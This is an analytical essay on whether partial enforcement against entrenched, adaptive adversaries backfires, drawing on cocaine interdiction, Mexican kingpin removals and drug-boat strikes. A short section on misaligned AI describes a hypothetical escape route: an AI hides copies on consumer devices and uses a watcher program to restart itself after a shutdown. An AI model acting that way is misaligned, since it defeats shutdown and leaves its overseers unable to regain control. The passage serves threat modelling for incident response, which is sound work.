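# When partial action against an entrenched, adaptive adversary backfires

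## The claim and the terms it needs

Governments and companies that fight a spread-out opponent can usually reach only part of it. A navy can close one smuggling route while others stay open. A court order may let a software company seize some of the servers behind a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), while the rest keep running in countries where the order has no force. The government or company then has to decide whether to disable the part it can reach.

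Partial action seems worthwhile because a smaller network does less damage than a bigger one, but an opponent that survives a blow may come out of it stronger. *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012) describes two versions of the "balloon effect" in drug policy. In the first, pressure on the trade in one place makes it grow by the same amount elsewhere. In the second, pressure makes the trade grow overall. Windle and Farrell think both are badly exaggerated. Six bodies of evidence bear on the second version, which is the claim at issue here: cocaine interdiction in Central America, the removal of cartel leaders in Mexico, four operations against botnets, police seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a site offline), the price cap on Russian oil, and the action against Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange under sanctions.

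A partial intervention is an action that removes or blocks only some of what an adversary needs to keep operating. An adversary is entrenched when its people, machines or money are spread so widely that no single action removes them all. It is adaptive when it changes its methods in response to measures against it.

The removal share is the fraction of an adversary's capacity that one action takes away. If a smuggling ring lands 100 crates a month with ten identical boats and the police seize four, the removal share is 40 per cent. If those four boats are larger than the rest and carry 70 of the 100 crates, it is 70 per cent. Which kind of action works best can depend on the removal share. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of a dark-web market. Deleting the users who held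 the network together worked well in large attacks. When the attack reached only a small part of the market, deleting many weakly connected users or flooding the market with noise deterred more deals.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the ten boats are alike, and the ring would keep landing 100 crates a month if left alone. The police seize four boats and look again a year later.

If the ring could not replace the boats it lost and still lands 60 crates a month, the police have done lasting damage. If it has bought four new boats and is back at 100, it has recovered. Recovery means the adversary returns to its earlier capacity without exceeding the path it was on. Displacement means the same activity moves to another place, method or operator, as when 60 crates still come by sea and the other 40 now cross the mountains by lorry or arrive on a rival's boats. If the ring is landing 130 crates a month,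 the seizure has backfired. A backfire leaves the adversary's capacity, or the total harm, higher than if nobody had acted.

People often confuse these and call anything short of lasting damage a failure. But a ring that took six months to climb evenly from 60 crates back to 100 landed about 120 fewer crates in that time, which may have justified four boats' worth of police work. Displacement is the outcome most often mistaken for backfire. In a press report that the Cato Institute quoted in July 2026, Jürgen Ebner, the acting chief of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned of a "waterbed effect", in which a crackdown in one area can move the problem to another. His warning concerns where the cocaine goes and leaves open whether more of it arrives.

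Windle and Farrell add that being forced to move costs traffickers money and takes time. The traffickers presumably picked their favourite route first, so the new one is likely to be longer, riskier or more expensive. In the example, perhaps only 25 of the 40 missing crates cross the mountains.

### Compared with what?

Whether an action backfired depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted, which cannot be observed. Suppose the ring was moving 100 crates a month before the raid and would have grown to 140 by the end of the year. The police seize four boats, return after twelve months and count 130. The raid seems to have backfired because the ring is 30 per cent bigger than before, but it is 10 crates a month smaller than it would have been without the raid. Now suppose the ring was losing customers and would have shrunk to 70. If it is moving 100 crates a month a year after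 the raid, that would look like recovery, even though the raid has left it 30 crates a month bigger than it would have been.

This problem is severe in real cases. European authorities have stepped up interceptions at the big ports, and according to the same press report, street prices for cocaine fell by an average of 18 per cent between 2014 and 2024 while the product became 44 per cent purer. Windle and Farrell would say that these figures cannot show that enforcement made things worse. In their view, the drug trade grew mainly because crop yields improved and because legitimate shipping and air freight expanded, giving smugglers more traffic to hide in, and it would have grown far more without the police. They call this the containment hypothesis. They also concede that the size of the trade without enforcement "cannot be known", which is a problem for their own hypothesis as well as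 for its opponents.

Backfire is also hard to measure. *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014) attributes the thin data on which disruption strategies work to the secrecy of criminal networks. Much of what outsiders see is a by-product of policing. In 2020 French, British and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. *The Paradox of Intervention* (Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) treats the massive drug seizures in Rotterdam a few months later as a sign of rapid recovery. That may be right, but seizures can rise because the trade has grown, or because police are searching harder or know better where to look.

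Sometimes a decent comparison does exist, and one of the better ones comes from an attempt to eradicate the European green crab, an invasive species, from Seadrift Lagoon in California. Researchers began trapping the crabs in 2009. By 2013 the population had fallen from 125,000 to fewer than 10,000, but in 2014 it was about 300,000 (UC Davis, *When ‘Eradicated’ Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*). The researchers saw no such increase in four other nearby bays (Grosholz, Ashton and Bradley 2021, *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*), so a good year for crabs along the whole coast is an unlikely explanation.

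According to the project's record at BCO-DMO, an archive of ocean research data, more than 97 per cent of the 2014 population were small crabs, which had multiplied once the adults were gone. The crabs had not learned anything, so a backfire does not require an adaptive adversary. Removing more than 90 per cent of the adults did not prevent one either. The backfire did not last. The population was much lower in 2015, and a first count that year would have made the effect look milder.

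Trapping does not always end this way. In *An integrated integral projection model*, a later model of the same species, light trapping left the long-run population about the same as no trapping would, while 2,800 of the most effective traps, set all year, cut it to a quarter. Police forces and sanctions offices rarely have cases without intervention, like the four untouched bays, to use for comparison.

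### A stronger adversary and greater harm

The definition of backfire covers both the adversary's capacity and the total harm, and either can change without the other. Grabosky's *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* gives the example of fences that football grounds put up against hooligans. The fences contributed to the deaths of spectators in the crush at Hillsborough in England, but they did not make the hooligans stronger. In the smuggling example, the police might close the harbour for a month and ruin the fishermen, even as the ring shrinks as planned.

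A ring that has grown to 130 crates but moved to an empty stretch of coast, where it no longer fights its rivals in the street, is stronger but may do less harm. Windle and Farrell recommend deliberately displacing the trade towards places and forms where it hurts fewer people. But displacement can also increase harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, calls displacement "malign" when the crime does more damage in its new location, for instance because it falls on more vulnerable people. This can happen even if the total number of crimes doesn't rise.

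### How a blow could strengthen its target

People who expect backfire usually have one or more of six mechanisms in mind:

- Learning: the adversary finds out which of its methods the defenders can defeat, and how they do it, and replaces those methods.
- Survival of the hardest members: the police catch the careless first, so the people left in business are on average more capable.
- Higher profits for survivors: supply falls, prices rise, and whoever is still selling earns more and can reinvest it.
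- Dispersal: a group with a centre breaks up into smaller groups without one, and the next raid has nothing central to hit.
- Parallel infrastructure: an adversary cut off from ordinary banks, ports or servers builds its own, beyond the defenders' reach.
- Loss of the defenders' sources of information: the raid uses up the informants, wiretaps or monitored servers through which the defenders had been watching.

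Windle and Farrell object to the idea of police "forcing" traffickers to become more sophisticated. They argue that if the more sophisticated method were easy and profitable, the traffickers would already have used it. Under pressure, some groups will fold, others will continue at a lower level, and those that reorganise will find it expensive. This argument is good when the adversary already knows its best option. It is weaker when the adversary had never looked for a better method, or when the new method has a large one-off cost that nobody would pay until they had to, as with parallel infrastructure. It does not apply when the survivors' profits rise because their competitors have been removed, since they need no new method.

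Van Elteren and colleagues focus on dispersal and the loss of information. They fitted a model to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, in which simulated criminals weigh the gains from working together against the risk, and tested different interventions. In some runs, criminal activity rose while the network became harder to see. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) presents this as the main lesson, but the detailed results are more mixed. Many of the simulated networks recovered. Arrests that targeted particular roles raised activity in some runs and lowered it in others, about equally, and interventions that failed often produced a surge that later faded. The model therefore supports the view that an intervention can backfire, but not that it generally does. Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal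 network after disruption*, simulated a street gang and warns that a network can become more tightly connected as it recovers, which is nearly the opposite of dispersal.

For ordinary crime, the evidence on displacement is fairly reassuring. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* cites a Dutch review of 55 studies that looked for displacement. Twenty-two found no sign of it. In the other 33, only some of the crime moved, and displacement did not increase crime in any of them. Windle and Farrell cite a larger review of 102 studies, 39 of which found the opposite of displacement, with crime also falling in places or ways that the police had not targeted. *Step 12* attributes the limited displacement to offenders' difficulty in adapting quickly. That is probably true of car thieves and corner dealers, but it means these reviews provide the least evidence about the adversaries in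 question here, which are by definition entrenched and adaptive.

### Why people now ask this about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The worrying case is a misaligned AI with distributed assets, meaning computers, copies of the system, money, accounts and human helpers in many places at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that an AI confined to data centres is fairly simple to shut down, but that tracking down many copies on home computers or a botnet could be "effectively impossible". Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that turning off the original system may help but still not stop a process that has spread to other systems. The first response would then very likely be a partial intervention. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses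 loss of control, a situation in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher expects a hostile AI to adapt to the response, and therefore separates containment, which stops an AI from operating or spreading freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat so that the authorities can safely lift containment. The difference matters because containment at the largest scale could mean cutting electricity, harming billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medical care, so there would be strong pressure to end it early. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical cases, the AI hides pieces of itself on consumer devices before the shutdown. A small program monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are easing, then restarts the AI with what it learned from the failed attempt.

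## Cocaine interdiction in Central America

Most of the world's cocaine comes from Colombia, Peru and Bolivia. According to Curtin, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), more than 80 per cent of what North Americans consume travels through Central America. A typical load leaves South America by fast boat, semi-submersible or plane and lands between Panama and Guatemala. Local haulage gangs, called *transportistas*, buy it, carry it to the next stop and sell it on, each time at a higher price, until it reaches Mexico and then the US border.

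Interdiction means seizing or disrupting these loads on the way. A US task force, Joint Interagency Task Force South, coordinates Coast Guard cutters, pursuit boats, armed helicopters and patrol aircraft at sea, while Central American police and soldiers work on land. The aim is to make cocaine scarce and smuggling expensive, so that retail prices rise and fewer people buy. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) report in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* that the United States allocated $4.7 billion to interdiction in fiscal year 2016, and that seizures had never exceeded 25 per cent of the estimated flow.

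Traffickers have moved their routes in response to interdiction. Phenomenal World (2024) describes how controls at sea in the Caribbean encouraged the Sinaloa Cartel, a Mexican trafficking organisation, to build up a Pacific route through Ecuador, with boats refuelling at the Galápagos Islands. Between 1996 and 2017, the area that interdiction forces have to watch grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles. Magliocca and colleagues think interdiction caused this spread and made the trade harder to eradicate, and they built a simulation called NarcoLogic to test the idea.

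### How NarcoLogic works

NarcoLogic is an agent-based model, in which many simulated decision-makers follow simple rules and their combined choices produce the overall pattern. Its map covers six countries from Guatemala to Panama. The researchers spread possible trafficking sites across the most suitable land, such as remote forest near a border, and linked them at random into a network running roughly north-west. The simulation runs in monthly steps for 180 months, ending in 2014.

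Each site has an agent representing a local haulage gang. It knows the prices on offer at the sites it can sell to and whether patrols have seized a load from it or its immediate neighbours. Two rival cartels choose which sites to use, based on profits and losses across their whole networks. A single agent represents all the patrols. No agent knows the best routes at the start, and the patrol agent does not know where the cocaine is, so it first guesses from geography (shipments are easier to catch on long hauls and harder to catch in remote places) and then learns from its own seizures.

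Each month, the cartels choose their sites and the patrols choose which stretches of route to watch (125 in the standard version of the model). If a load crosses a watched stretch, the patrols seize all of it. Both sides then update their choices for the next month.

The haulage gangs revise their estimate of the risk on each link. In the standard version, the estimate is the number of past seizures plus 2, divided by the number of months observed plus 2.5. A gang with no experience of a link therefore assumes an 80 per cent chance of losing a load there. The estimate falls to 16 per cent after ten months without a seizure, or to 24 per cent if there was a seizure in one of those months. A higher estimate adds a risk premium to the price of cocaine at the far end of the link.

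Each month, the cartel adds up the value of what it lost and compares it with a tolerance, a set percentage of that month's biggest profit margin. If losses exceed the tolerance, the cartel opens new sites, and it opens more of them when the excess is larger. If losses stay below the tolerance, it drops its riskiest sites, because it loses a share of the profit at every extra stop on the way north.

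Patrols keep returning to the stretches where they seized the most until the hauls shrink. Their capacity grows when they seize more than their target of 30 per cent of the flow and shrinks when they seize less. The researchers based this rule on what they call the "arms race" mentality of US policy.

### What the model reproduced

The researchers compared NarcoLogic's output with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US government's record of known and suspected cocaine shipments. The simulated flows correlated significantly with the recorded ones in five areas, including Costa Rica and Gracias a Dios in Honduras. These matches are weaker evidence for the model than they would otherwise be, because the researchers had tuned it to at least three of the five areas. The model did badly in Petén, in northern Guatemala, even though they had tuned it to that area too. A version without the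 cartels did worse almost everywhere and sent no cocaine through some remote areas that traffickers used. That supports the idea that somebody with an overview of the network coordinates the routes.

NarcoLogic also reproduced the trade's historical shift south. Early on, the simulated traffickers sent loads straight to the northern countries, which required few middlemen but exposed each load over a long distance. Seizures pushed them towards shorter trips. The first shipments through Panama came, on average, between 2006 and 2008 and were concentrated at a few sites. Once patrols followed, the traffickers split the loads among many shifting sites, which researchers call the "cockroach effect", and the total passing through Panama kept growing.

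When Magliocca and colleagues increased the patrols' capacity in their model, the patrols seized more cocaine by weight and the typical delivery got smaller. But raising capacity above the standard level did not significantly change the total value seized. The model's prices help explain how this can happen. A kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 with each kilometre north, so it is worth about $8,960 after 1,000 kilometres. Patrols can therefore double the weight they seize without costing the traffickers more, if they catch more of it near the start of the journey.

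Extra capacity did not reduce the number of active sites either. The researchers conclude that trafficking is as widespread and hard to eradicate as it is "because of interdiction". That goes further than their results, because their article compares more interdiction with less and reports no run without any. More capacity also left fewer routes in use at any one time, with more value passing through each site, so trafficking did not simply spread. The researchers set the total amount of cocaine entering Central America in the model using the government database. The simulated traffickers cannot order more, so NarcoLogic could not have shown that interdiction increases the supply, even if it does.

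In *NarcoLogic*, the model's entry in a public code library, Magliocca (2019) says the model aims to show that current efforts make trafficking networks more "widespread, resilient, and economically powerful". The simulation supports the first two claims to some extent but offers little support for the third, because pressure displaced traffickers to less profitable routes.

The displacement may still be harmful, because cocaine tends to bring violence, corruption, land grabs and forest clearance to new districts. *Towards spatially disaggregated cocaine supply chain modeling*, a later paper that builds on this work, cites a 2022 study in which the NarcoLogic team found that traffickers under pressure from law enforcement targeted protected areas and Indigenous territories. Total harm could therefore rise even as traffickers earn less, although NarcoLogic does not measure harm.

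### Later models

In *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022) replaced the patrols' simple learning rule with one that optimizes their placement within realistic limits, such as the US Coast Guard needing permission to enter another country's waters. They kept 16 units on land in every run, added up to six in the eastern Pacific and four in the Caribbean, and ran each combination 30 times. More units again led to more seizures and more cocaine seized, but the total value seized again did not change significantly, because traffickers sent smaller loads over shorter distances.

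The evidence on spreading is less clear. According to the abstract, the number of active sites rose or stayed the same; according to the conclusion, extra patrols had little effect on it. The researchers advise readers to interpret differences between the scenarios only qualitatively. They also acknowledge that the simulated traffickers can deal with anyone in the network, which makes the simulated trade more flexible than the real one. This assumption will tend to make the model overstate displacement.

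Peters, Oetker and colleagues (2026), in *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects*, modeled cocaine moving between 224 countries and territories by the land and sea routes with the least total risk of interception. When European ports in the model inspected more ships from Panama, cocaine shifted to other routes, including Brazil to Belgium and Ecuador to France. When the ports inspected more ships from all of Latin America and the Caribbean, it came in through Morocco, Russia and Britain instead.

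This model also holds supply and demand fixed, so displacement is close to guaranteed. But it supports enforcement in one respect. The traffickers were already using the least risky routes they could find, so extra inspections can only raise their total risk or leave it unchanged. This is a mathematical version of Windle and Farrell's argument about second-best routes.

### How a seizure draws in new carriers

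Displacement works through prices. Seizures make a route riskier, so smugglers demand more money to use it, and the higher fee attracts people who previously had no reason to take part.

Suppose a crew carries a tonne of cocaine by the direct route. Fuel, wages and wear on the boat cost $50,000. The crew has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and thinks of capture as a $500,000 loss, so it wants another $50,000 for the risk and charges $100,000 in total. A group of fishermen knows a longer route along the coast, where the risk is also 10 per cent but running costs are $80,000. They would need $130,000, so nobody hires them.

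Now patrols double the risk on the direct route to 20 per cent, so the crew has to charge $150,000 to make the trip worthwhile. The fishermen can undercut that, and if there are enough of them, the fee settles at about $130,000. Cocaine then moves along the coast, through villages that had no part in the trade before.

Each load costs traffickers $30,000 more to move, which leaves them worse off but adds only $30 a kilogram. Reason (2026) gives a street price of $60 to $100 a gram in many US cities, or at least $60,000 a kilogram, so the increase is at most 0.05 per cent of that price. Seized cocaine is also cheap to replace so early in its journey. Patrols can therefore cause smugglers real trouble without noticeably raising the price buyers pay.

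The example does not show a backfire in capacity. If the patrols ended, the direct route would be cheapest again and the fishermen would lose the work. The traffickers would gain only if the fishermen became so good at smuggling that they could do it for less than $100,000. That is possible, but it requires learning as well as the price mechanism.

### Seizures that did cause scarcity

Traffickers as a group can also gain if seizures are large enough to make cocaine scarce. Suppose they sell 100 kilograms at $20,000 each and take in $2 million. If seizures remove ten kilograms and the price rises to $24,000, the remaining 90 kilograms bring in $2.16 million, and traffickers who lost nothing earn a fifth more than before. If the price rises only to $21,000, total revenue falls to $1.89 million. Revenue rises when demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers cut back relatively little as the price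 goes up.

*Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejia and Restrepo, 2014) applies a model based on this logic to Mexico. When scarcity raises revenue, traffickers have more to fight over, and they cannot settle their disputes in court. The paper estimates that more efficient interdiction in Colombia may account for 21.2 per cent of the increase in homicides in northern Mexico between 2006 and 2010, and for 46 per cent of the increase in drug-related homicides. The Mexican government was also killing and capturing cartel leaders in those years, which could have caused much of the remaining increase. The estimates come from an early working paper. The version published in 2020 uses monthly changes in the scarcity created by Colombian seizures, a useful design because Colombian police probably do not time their seizures by events in northern Mexico.

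If the estimates are roughly right, Colombian seizures made cocaine scarce enough to change behaviour in another country, which is evidence against the idea that enforcement never affects supply. The estimates also show how an action can succeed by one measure and backfire by another, since less cocaine reached the market but more people died over it, at least in the short run. Castillo and Kronick describe this as a trade-off in which a government that pursues lower supply accepts more violence when interdiction raises traffickers' profits.

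Interdiction does not seem to reduce the cocaine supply for long. Magliocca and colleagues cite the US government's own assessments that it has, at best, a brief effect on supply and retail prices. US wholesale prices have fallen a long way since 1980. Supporters of interdiction reply that cocaine still costs more than it would in a legal market. Both claims can be true, but neither measures the effect of additional interdiction.

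### The boat strikes since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and it later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike* records the 68th on 25 August 2026. By 30 November the campaign had killed 249 people, including those presumed dead, according to StoptheDrugWar.org's *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026). The military has not publicly shown that the boats carried drugs.

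At first, prices responded much as the theory predicts. After at least 21 strikes, the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), Terry Cole, told CBS News that a kilogram of cocaine cost 30 to 45 per cent more, and that boat captains and engines had also become more expensive. Two months into the campaign, DEA analysts also found that it had disrupted routes and that prices and drug-related violence had risen.

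By July 2026 the analysts had concluded that prices were back at their earlier level and that the strikes had not noticeably affected availability. *The Washington Post* obtained their assessment, and Inland News Today's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) carries part of the Post's report. Smugglers had switched to larger boats and were staying close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire. Pentagon officials told Congress that the strikes had not reduced the purity of cocaine either. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that adaptation does not mean the pressure is ineffective, and that the campaign imposes "systemic friction" on the traffickers.

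Other figures support this, though some are weak evidence. In March a Pentagon official, Joseph Humire, told Congress that movements of drug vessels had fallen by 20 per cent in the Caribbean and 25 per cent in the eastern Pacific, according to The Intercept. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Boat strikes have not reduced drug smuggling into the U.S., DEA finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has claimed a much larger fall, of 97 per cent, in drugs arriving by sea. Even with fewer vessel movements, the amount of cocaine may not have fallen if the boats are now bigger. US customs officers seized about 43,300 pounds of cocaine in the eight months before the strikes and 47,800 in the eight months after they began, according to Reason. This 10 per cent rise could reflect more smuggling, more intensive searches or chance.

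The DEA attributes the fall in prices to smugglers adapting, but prices may have fallen partly because the pressure eased. The strikes killed about 31 people a month in the last four months of 2025 and about 16 a month in the first half of 2026. *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), the Lead Inspector General's oversight report to Congress for April to June, also notes that a significant number of ships and personnel had left the area. Without the strikes, prices might have fallen below their old level, given how fast world production has been growing. After 11 months of strikes, law enforcement officials told Winkie and Lybrand of CNN that they were uncertain about the lasting impact.

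On present evidence, the traffickers recovered in under a year, mostly by displacement, and there is no sign that they now move more cocaine than they would have without the campaign. But unless the strikes have saved lives in some way that nobody has yet measured, they appear to have backfired by increasing total harm, with 249 deaths and no lasting reduction in supply. Humire credited the campaign with a 20 per cent fall in overdose deaths as of September 2025, but the first strike took place only that month.

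The campaign may also have made it harder for the United States to track the trade. *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl* (Oyer, 2026) reports that allies have balked at sharing intelligence, and the *Post* says that the strikes are undermining traditional investigative methods. Interdiction at sea depends on knowing which boat to stop, so losing this information could reduce seizures long after the strikes end.

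## Removing cartel leaders in Mexico

Interdiction targets cocaine and the boats that carry it. Since December 2006, Mexico has also targeted the people who run the cartels. Eleven days after taking office, President Felipe Calderón sent thousands of soldiers and federal police into his home state, Michoacán, where a new trafficking group had set off a wave of violence. The campaign spread to other states. It differed from earlier campaigns in its "kingpin strategy" of capturing or killing cartel leaders, which the DEA had developed against Colombian traffickers in the early 1990s (Wrate and Saul 2026, *The Kingpin Fallacy*). In March 2009 the Mexican government released a list of its 37 most wanted drug lords, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. Later presidents kept removing leaders.

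Supporters of the strategy argue that a cartel depends on its leader's contacts and reputation, and that disorder in the lower ranks should weaken it. Some evidence from other kinds of armed group supports this. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) cites Johnston, who found that insurgencies were more likely to end when a government removed a leader than when it tried and failed. It also cites Price, who argues that removal works when the leader is essential and hard to replace. That condition is a problem for the strategy in Mexico, because cartels recruit mostly by promising money, and many recruits would like to be the leader.

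Critics expect removing a leader to increase violence for several reasons. Would-be successors fight each other, and rival cartels attack while their competitor is weak. Local gangs that used to take orders from above may turn to kidnapping and extortion, which are easier to organise than long-distance smuggling. García-Ponce (2026) adds in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* that the strategy can make bosses shortsighted, because somebody who expects to be dead or in prison in two years has less reason to keep a truce.

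### Murders after a removal

Calderón and colleagues studied 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and the end of 2010. A lieutenant runs a cartel's business in one area and answers to the leader. For each municipality where the government removed one of them, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of municipalities without removals whose homicides had followed almost the same path over the previous five and a half years. If homicides then rise in the real municipality but not in the synthetic control, the removal is the likely cause.

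In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, the study's stand-in for cartel killings, were 36.5 per cent higher than in the control. Homicides of people outside this group were 34 per cent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after that, but in neighbouring municipalities homicides of people outside this group rose by about 30 per cent in the next six months. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the same municipality, but it led to more killings in neighbouring municipalities that had something worth fighting over, such as a port, an airport or a border crossing.

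The results for leaders come from only 13 municipalities. They also leave out Ciudad Juárez, where a fifth of all drug-related homicides took place, because no combination of other places could reproduce its history.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, found a larger and longer-lasting effect. They studied the first capture of a senior figure from each of the five cartels or alliances that existed in 2006, and compared places where that cartel had already been operating with places where it had not. The homicide rate in the municipality of capture rose by about 80 per cent and stayed higher for at least a year. In more distant parts of the cartel's territory, the increase was 7 per cent at first and 18 per cent after a year. They estimate that these captures led to 11,626 additional homicides by the end of 2010 and account for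 roughly a quarter of the rise in the national homicide rate since 2006.

Five arrests are a small sample for that conclusion, and three of the five men were regional lieutenants, the rank whose removal had no clear local effect in the other study. The effect may also appear longer partly because Lindo and Padilla-Romo deliberately include the consequences of any later captures that the first one made possible.

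Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, reports a different sequence, in which violence falls briefly and then rises as groups break up and new ones form. The initial fall appears only when the government arrests a mid-level leader instead of killing him. García-Ponce suggests that an arrested boss may keep some influence from prison, which delays the fight over who succeeds him. Phillips and Calderón and colleagues therefore disagree less than it seems about the first months after a top leader is removed. Both find that lieutenants are the safer target, at least in the place where the arrest happens.

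In all three studies the government chose whom to go after and where. Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) came closer to an experiment by comparing municipalities where President Calderón's party, the PAN, narrowly won the mayor's office with those where it narrowly lost. PAN mayors tended to help with the federal campaign, and luck largely determines who wins a very close election. Municipalities had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year after a narrow PAN win than after a narrow loss. Most drug-related killings in Mexico in this period were traffickers killing other traffickers, and the increase was concentrated in the places most valuable to them. Dell concludes that rivals were trying to take territory from groups that the crackdown had weakened.

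Dell's comparison is strong evidence that a crackdown on an established cartel encourages its competitors to attack it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of removing a cartel's leader, because leader removals were only one part of the crackdowns it covers.

Dell also tested whether the crackdowns diverted drugs elsewhere. In a simple model, traffickers took the cheapest road route from the municipalities that produced drugs to the US border, and a narrow PAN win made a municipality more expensive to cross. When a predicted route moved into a new municipality, the value of drugs actually seized there rose by 18 per cent. The chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. Dell had not used the seizures to build the model, so this is better evidence of displacement than the simulations of Central American transit routes.

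### Was violence rising anyway?

Alejandro Poiré, who was President Calderón's security spokesman, and María Teresa Martínez argued in 2011 that critics had cause and effect backwards. Poiré and Martínez said violence was high where the government had intervened because it had intervened where gangs were already at war.

This was true of Michoacán, where the homicide rate grew dramatically in the year before the troops arrived, but not of the country as a whole. Lindo and Padilla-Romo show that the national rate had been stable at about 0.8 homicides per 100,000 people a month. It dropped when the campaign began, partly recovered, and began a sustained rise only in January 2008, when the authorities made the drug war's first arrest of a cartel leader, Alfredo Beltrán Leyva. By the end of 2010 it was 150 per cent above its level before the campaign.

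Timing at the national level is weak evidence because many other things happened in 2008, but the local evidence is stronger. Neither Lindo and Padilla-Romo nor Calderón and colleagues found that homicides were departing from their expected path before a capture. Lindo and Padilla-Romo also found no change in domestic violence or infant mortality, which should have risen if the affected places were simply becoming more violent in general or poorer.

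These checks leave open the possibility that a cartel about to attack a rival first tells the army where the rival's leader is hiding. The capture and the war would then coincide, but the war would have happened even without the capture. Calderón and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out changes of this kind. Dell's method largely rules them out because the electoral calendar set the timing.

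Poiré and Martínez were right that other factors also contributed to the violence. Drug-related violence doubled even in municipalities where the PAN narrowly lost, though it grew to 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won. By Lindo and Padilla-Romo's own figures, about three quarters of the national increase had causes other than the removal of leaders. One may be the cocaine shortage that seizures in Colombia created. Removing leaders did make Mexico more violent, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the increase.

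### Did the cartels split?

The usual explanation for the violence is that cartels split when they lose their leaders, and the factions then fight. Contreras Velasco (2023), in *Unintended consequences of state action*, followed 11 criminal organisations from 2004 to 2020, a total of 187 organisation-years. Organisations had a leader killed or extradited in 24 of those organisation-years, and split in 18 of the 24. No organisation split in the other 163.

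This pattern may look stronger than it is. Because the data are yearly, an organisation that split in March and lost its leader in November counts as support for the theory, even though the split came first. Historians of a cartel may also be more likely to call a quarrel a split if it came just after a famous arrest.

The political scientist Jane Esberg collected data on many more groups from blogs where anonymous citizens report on the drug war. Writing for the Modern War Institute, she reported 76 groups in 2009 and 205 in 2020. The most powerful cartels had no challenger in 47 per cent of their areas in 2010 but in only 29 per cent by 2020. On average, one additional group began operating in a cartel's territory after the cartel lost its leader.

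Esberg later revised the data, which now cover 473 groups between June 2009 and October 2020. Of the 450 that could be linked to a municipality, nine were major cartels, 177 were cells working for a larger cartel, 93 were splinters that had broken away from one, and 171 had no known link to any. Esberg compared municipalities where a cartel had recently lost a leader with other municipalities, and again found more groups after a removal. Most of the additional small groups were cells and splinters, as the usual explanation predicts.

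Other results fit it less well. The number of major cartels in a territory was already increasing before the leader fell, so some cartels probably lost their leaders because competitors had weakened them. Esberg therefore does not claim that the removals caused the splits. Rising petrol prices also led existing groups to move into municipalities with pipelines to steal fuel, and this could happen without any arrests. Well over a third of the groups are not known to be fragments of a cartel, although the blogs may have missed the connection. Only some of these 473 groups therefore fit the popular comparison to the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew two heads for each one cut off.

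### Weaker groups, more murders

Suppose a cartel with 900 gunmen controls a port and ships ten tonnes of drugs a month. The army captures its leader, and the cartel breaks into three gangs of 300 that fight over the port. Each gang is weaker than the old cartel, and perhaps none of them could bribe a state governor or shut down a city. But many more people die, and if the three gangs together still ship ten tonnes a month, the drug trade has not shrunk.

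Whether the capture backfired depends on what the government wanted. It has reduced the threat that any one group poses to the state, increased the total harm and left trafficking capacity unchanged. The reduced threat and the increased harm can easily have the same cause, because a group too weak to dominate its territory has to fight for it. But the Mexico Violence Resource Project notes that past some threshold, further splitting may not increase violence.

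There is little sign that removals reduced trafficking capacity. Wrate and Saul report that cocaine and methamphetamine in the United States have kept roughly the same street price and purity since 2006, or become cheaper. Dell notes that Mexican heroin gained a larger share of the US market during President Calderón's campaign, and thinks it unlikely that other drugs became much scarcer. However, the campaign does not isolate the effect of removing leaders, because other enforcement changed too. According to Calderón and colleagues, the government seized 20 per cent less cocaine between 2007 and 2012 than in the previous six years and destroyed 38 per cent fewer drug crops. This may explain some of the trade's resilience.

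None of this shows that removals made the trade bigger than it would otherwise have been. The best candidate for a backfire in capacity is a single organisation, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). It emerged from an older group, the Milenio Cartel, after a series of killings, arrests and internal fractures, according to InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026). The death of Ignacio Coronel, a Sinaloa Cartel leader, in July 2010 helped reshape crime in Jalisco, and Sinaloa's alliance with Milenio collapsed afterwards. Genevieve Kotarska of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Wrate and Saul that CJNG's leader then benefited for years as the security forces removed his rivals.

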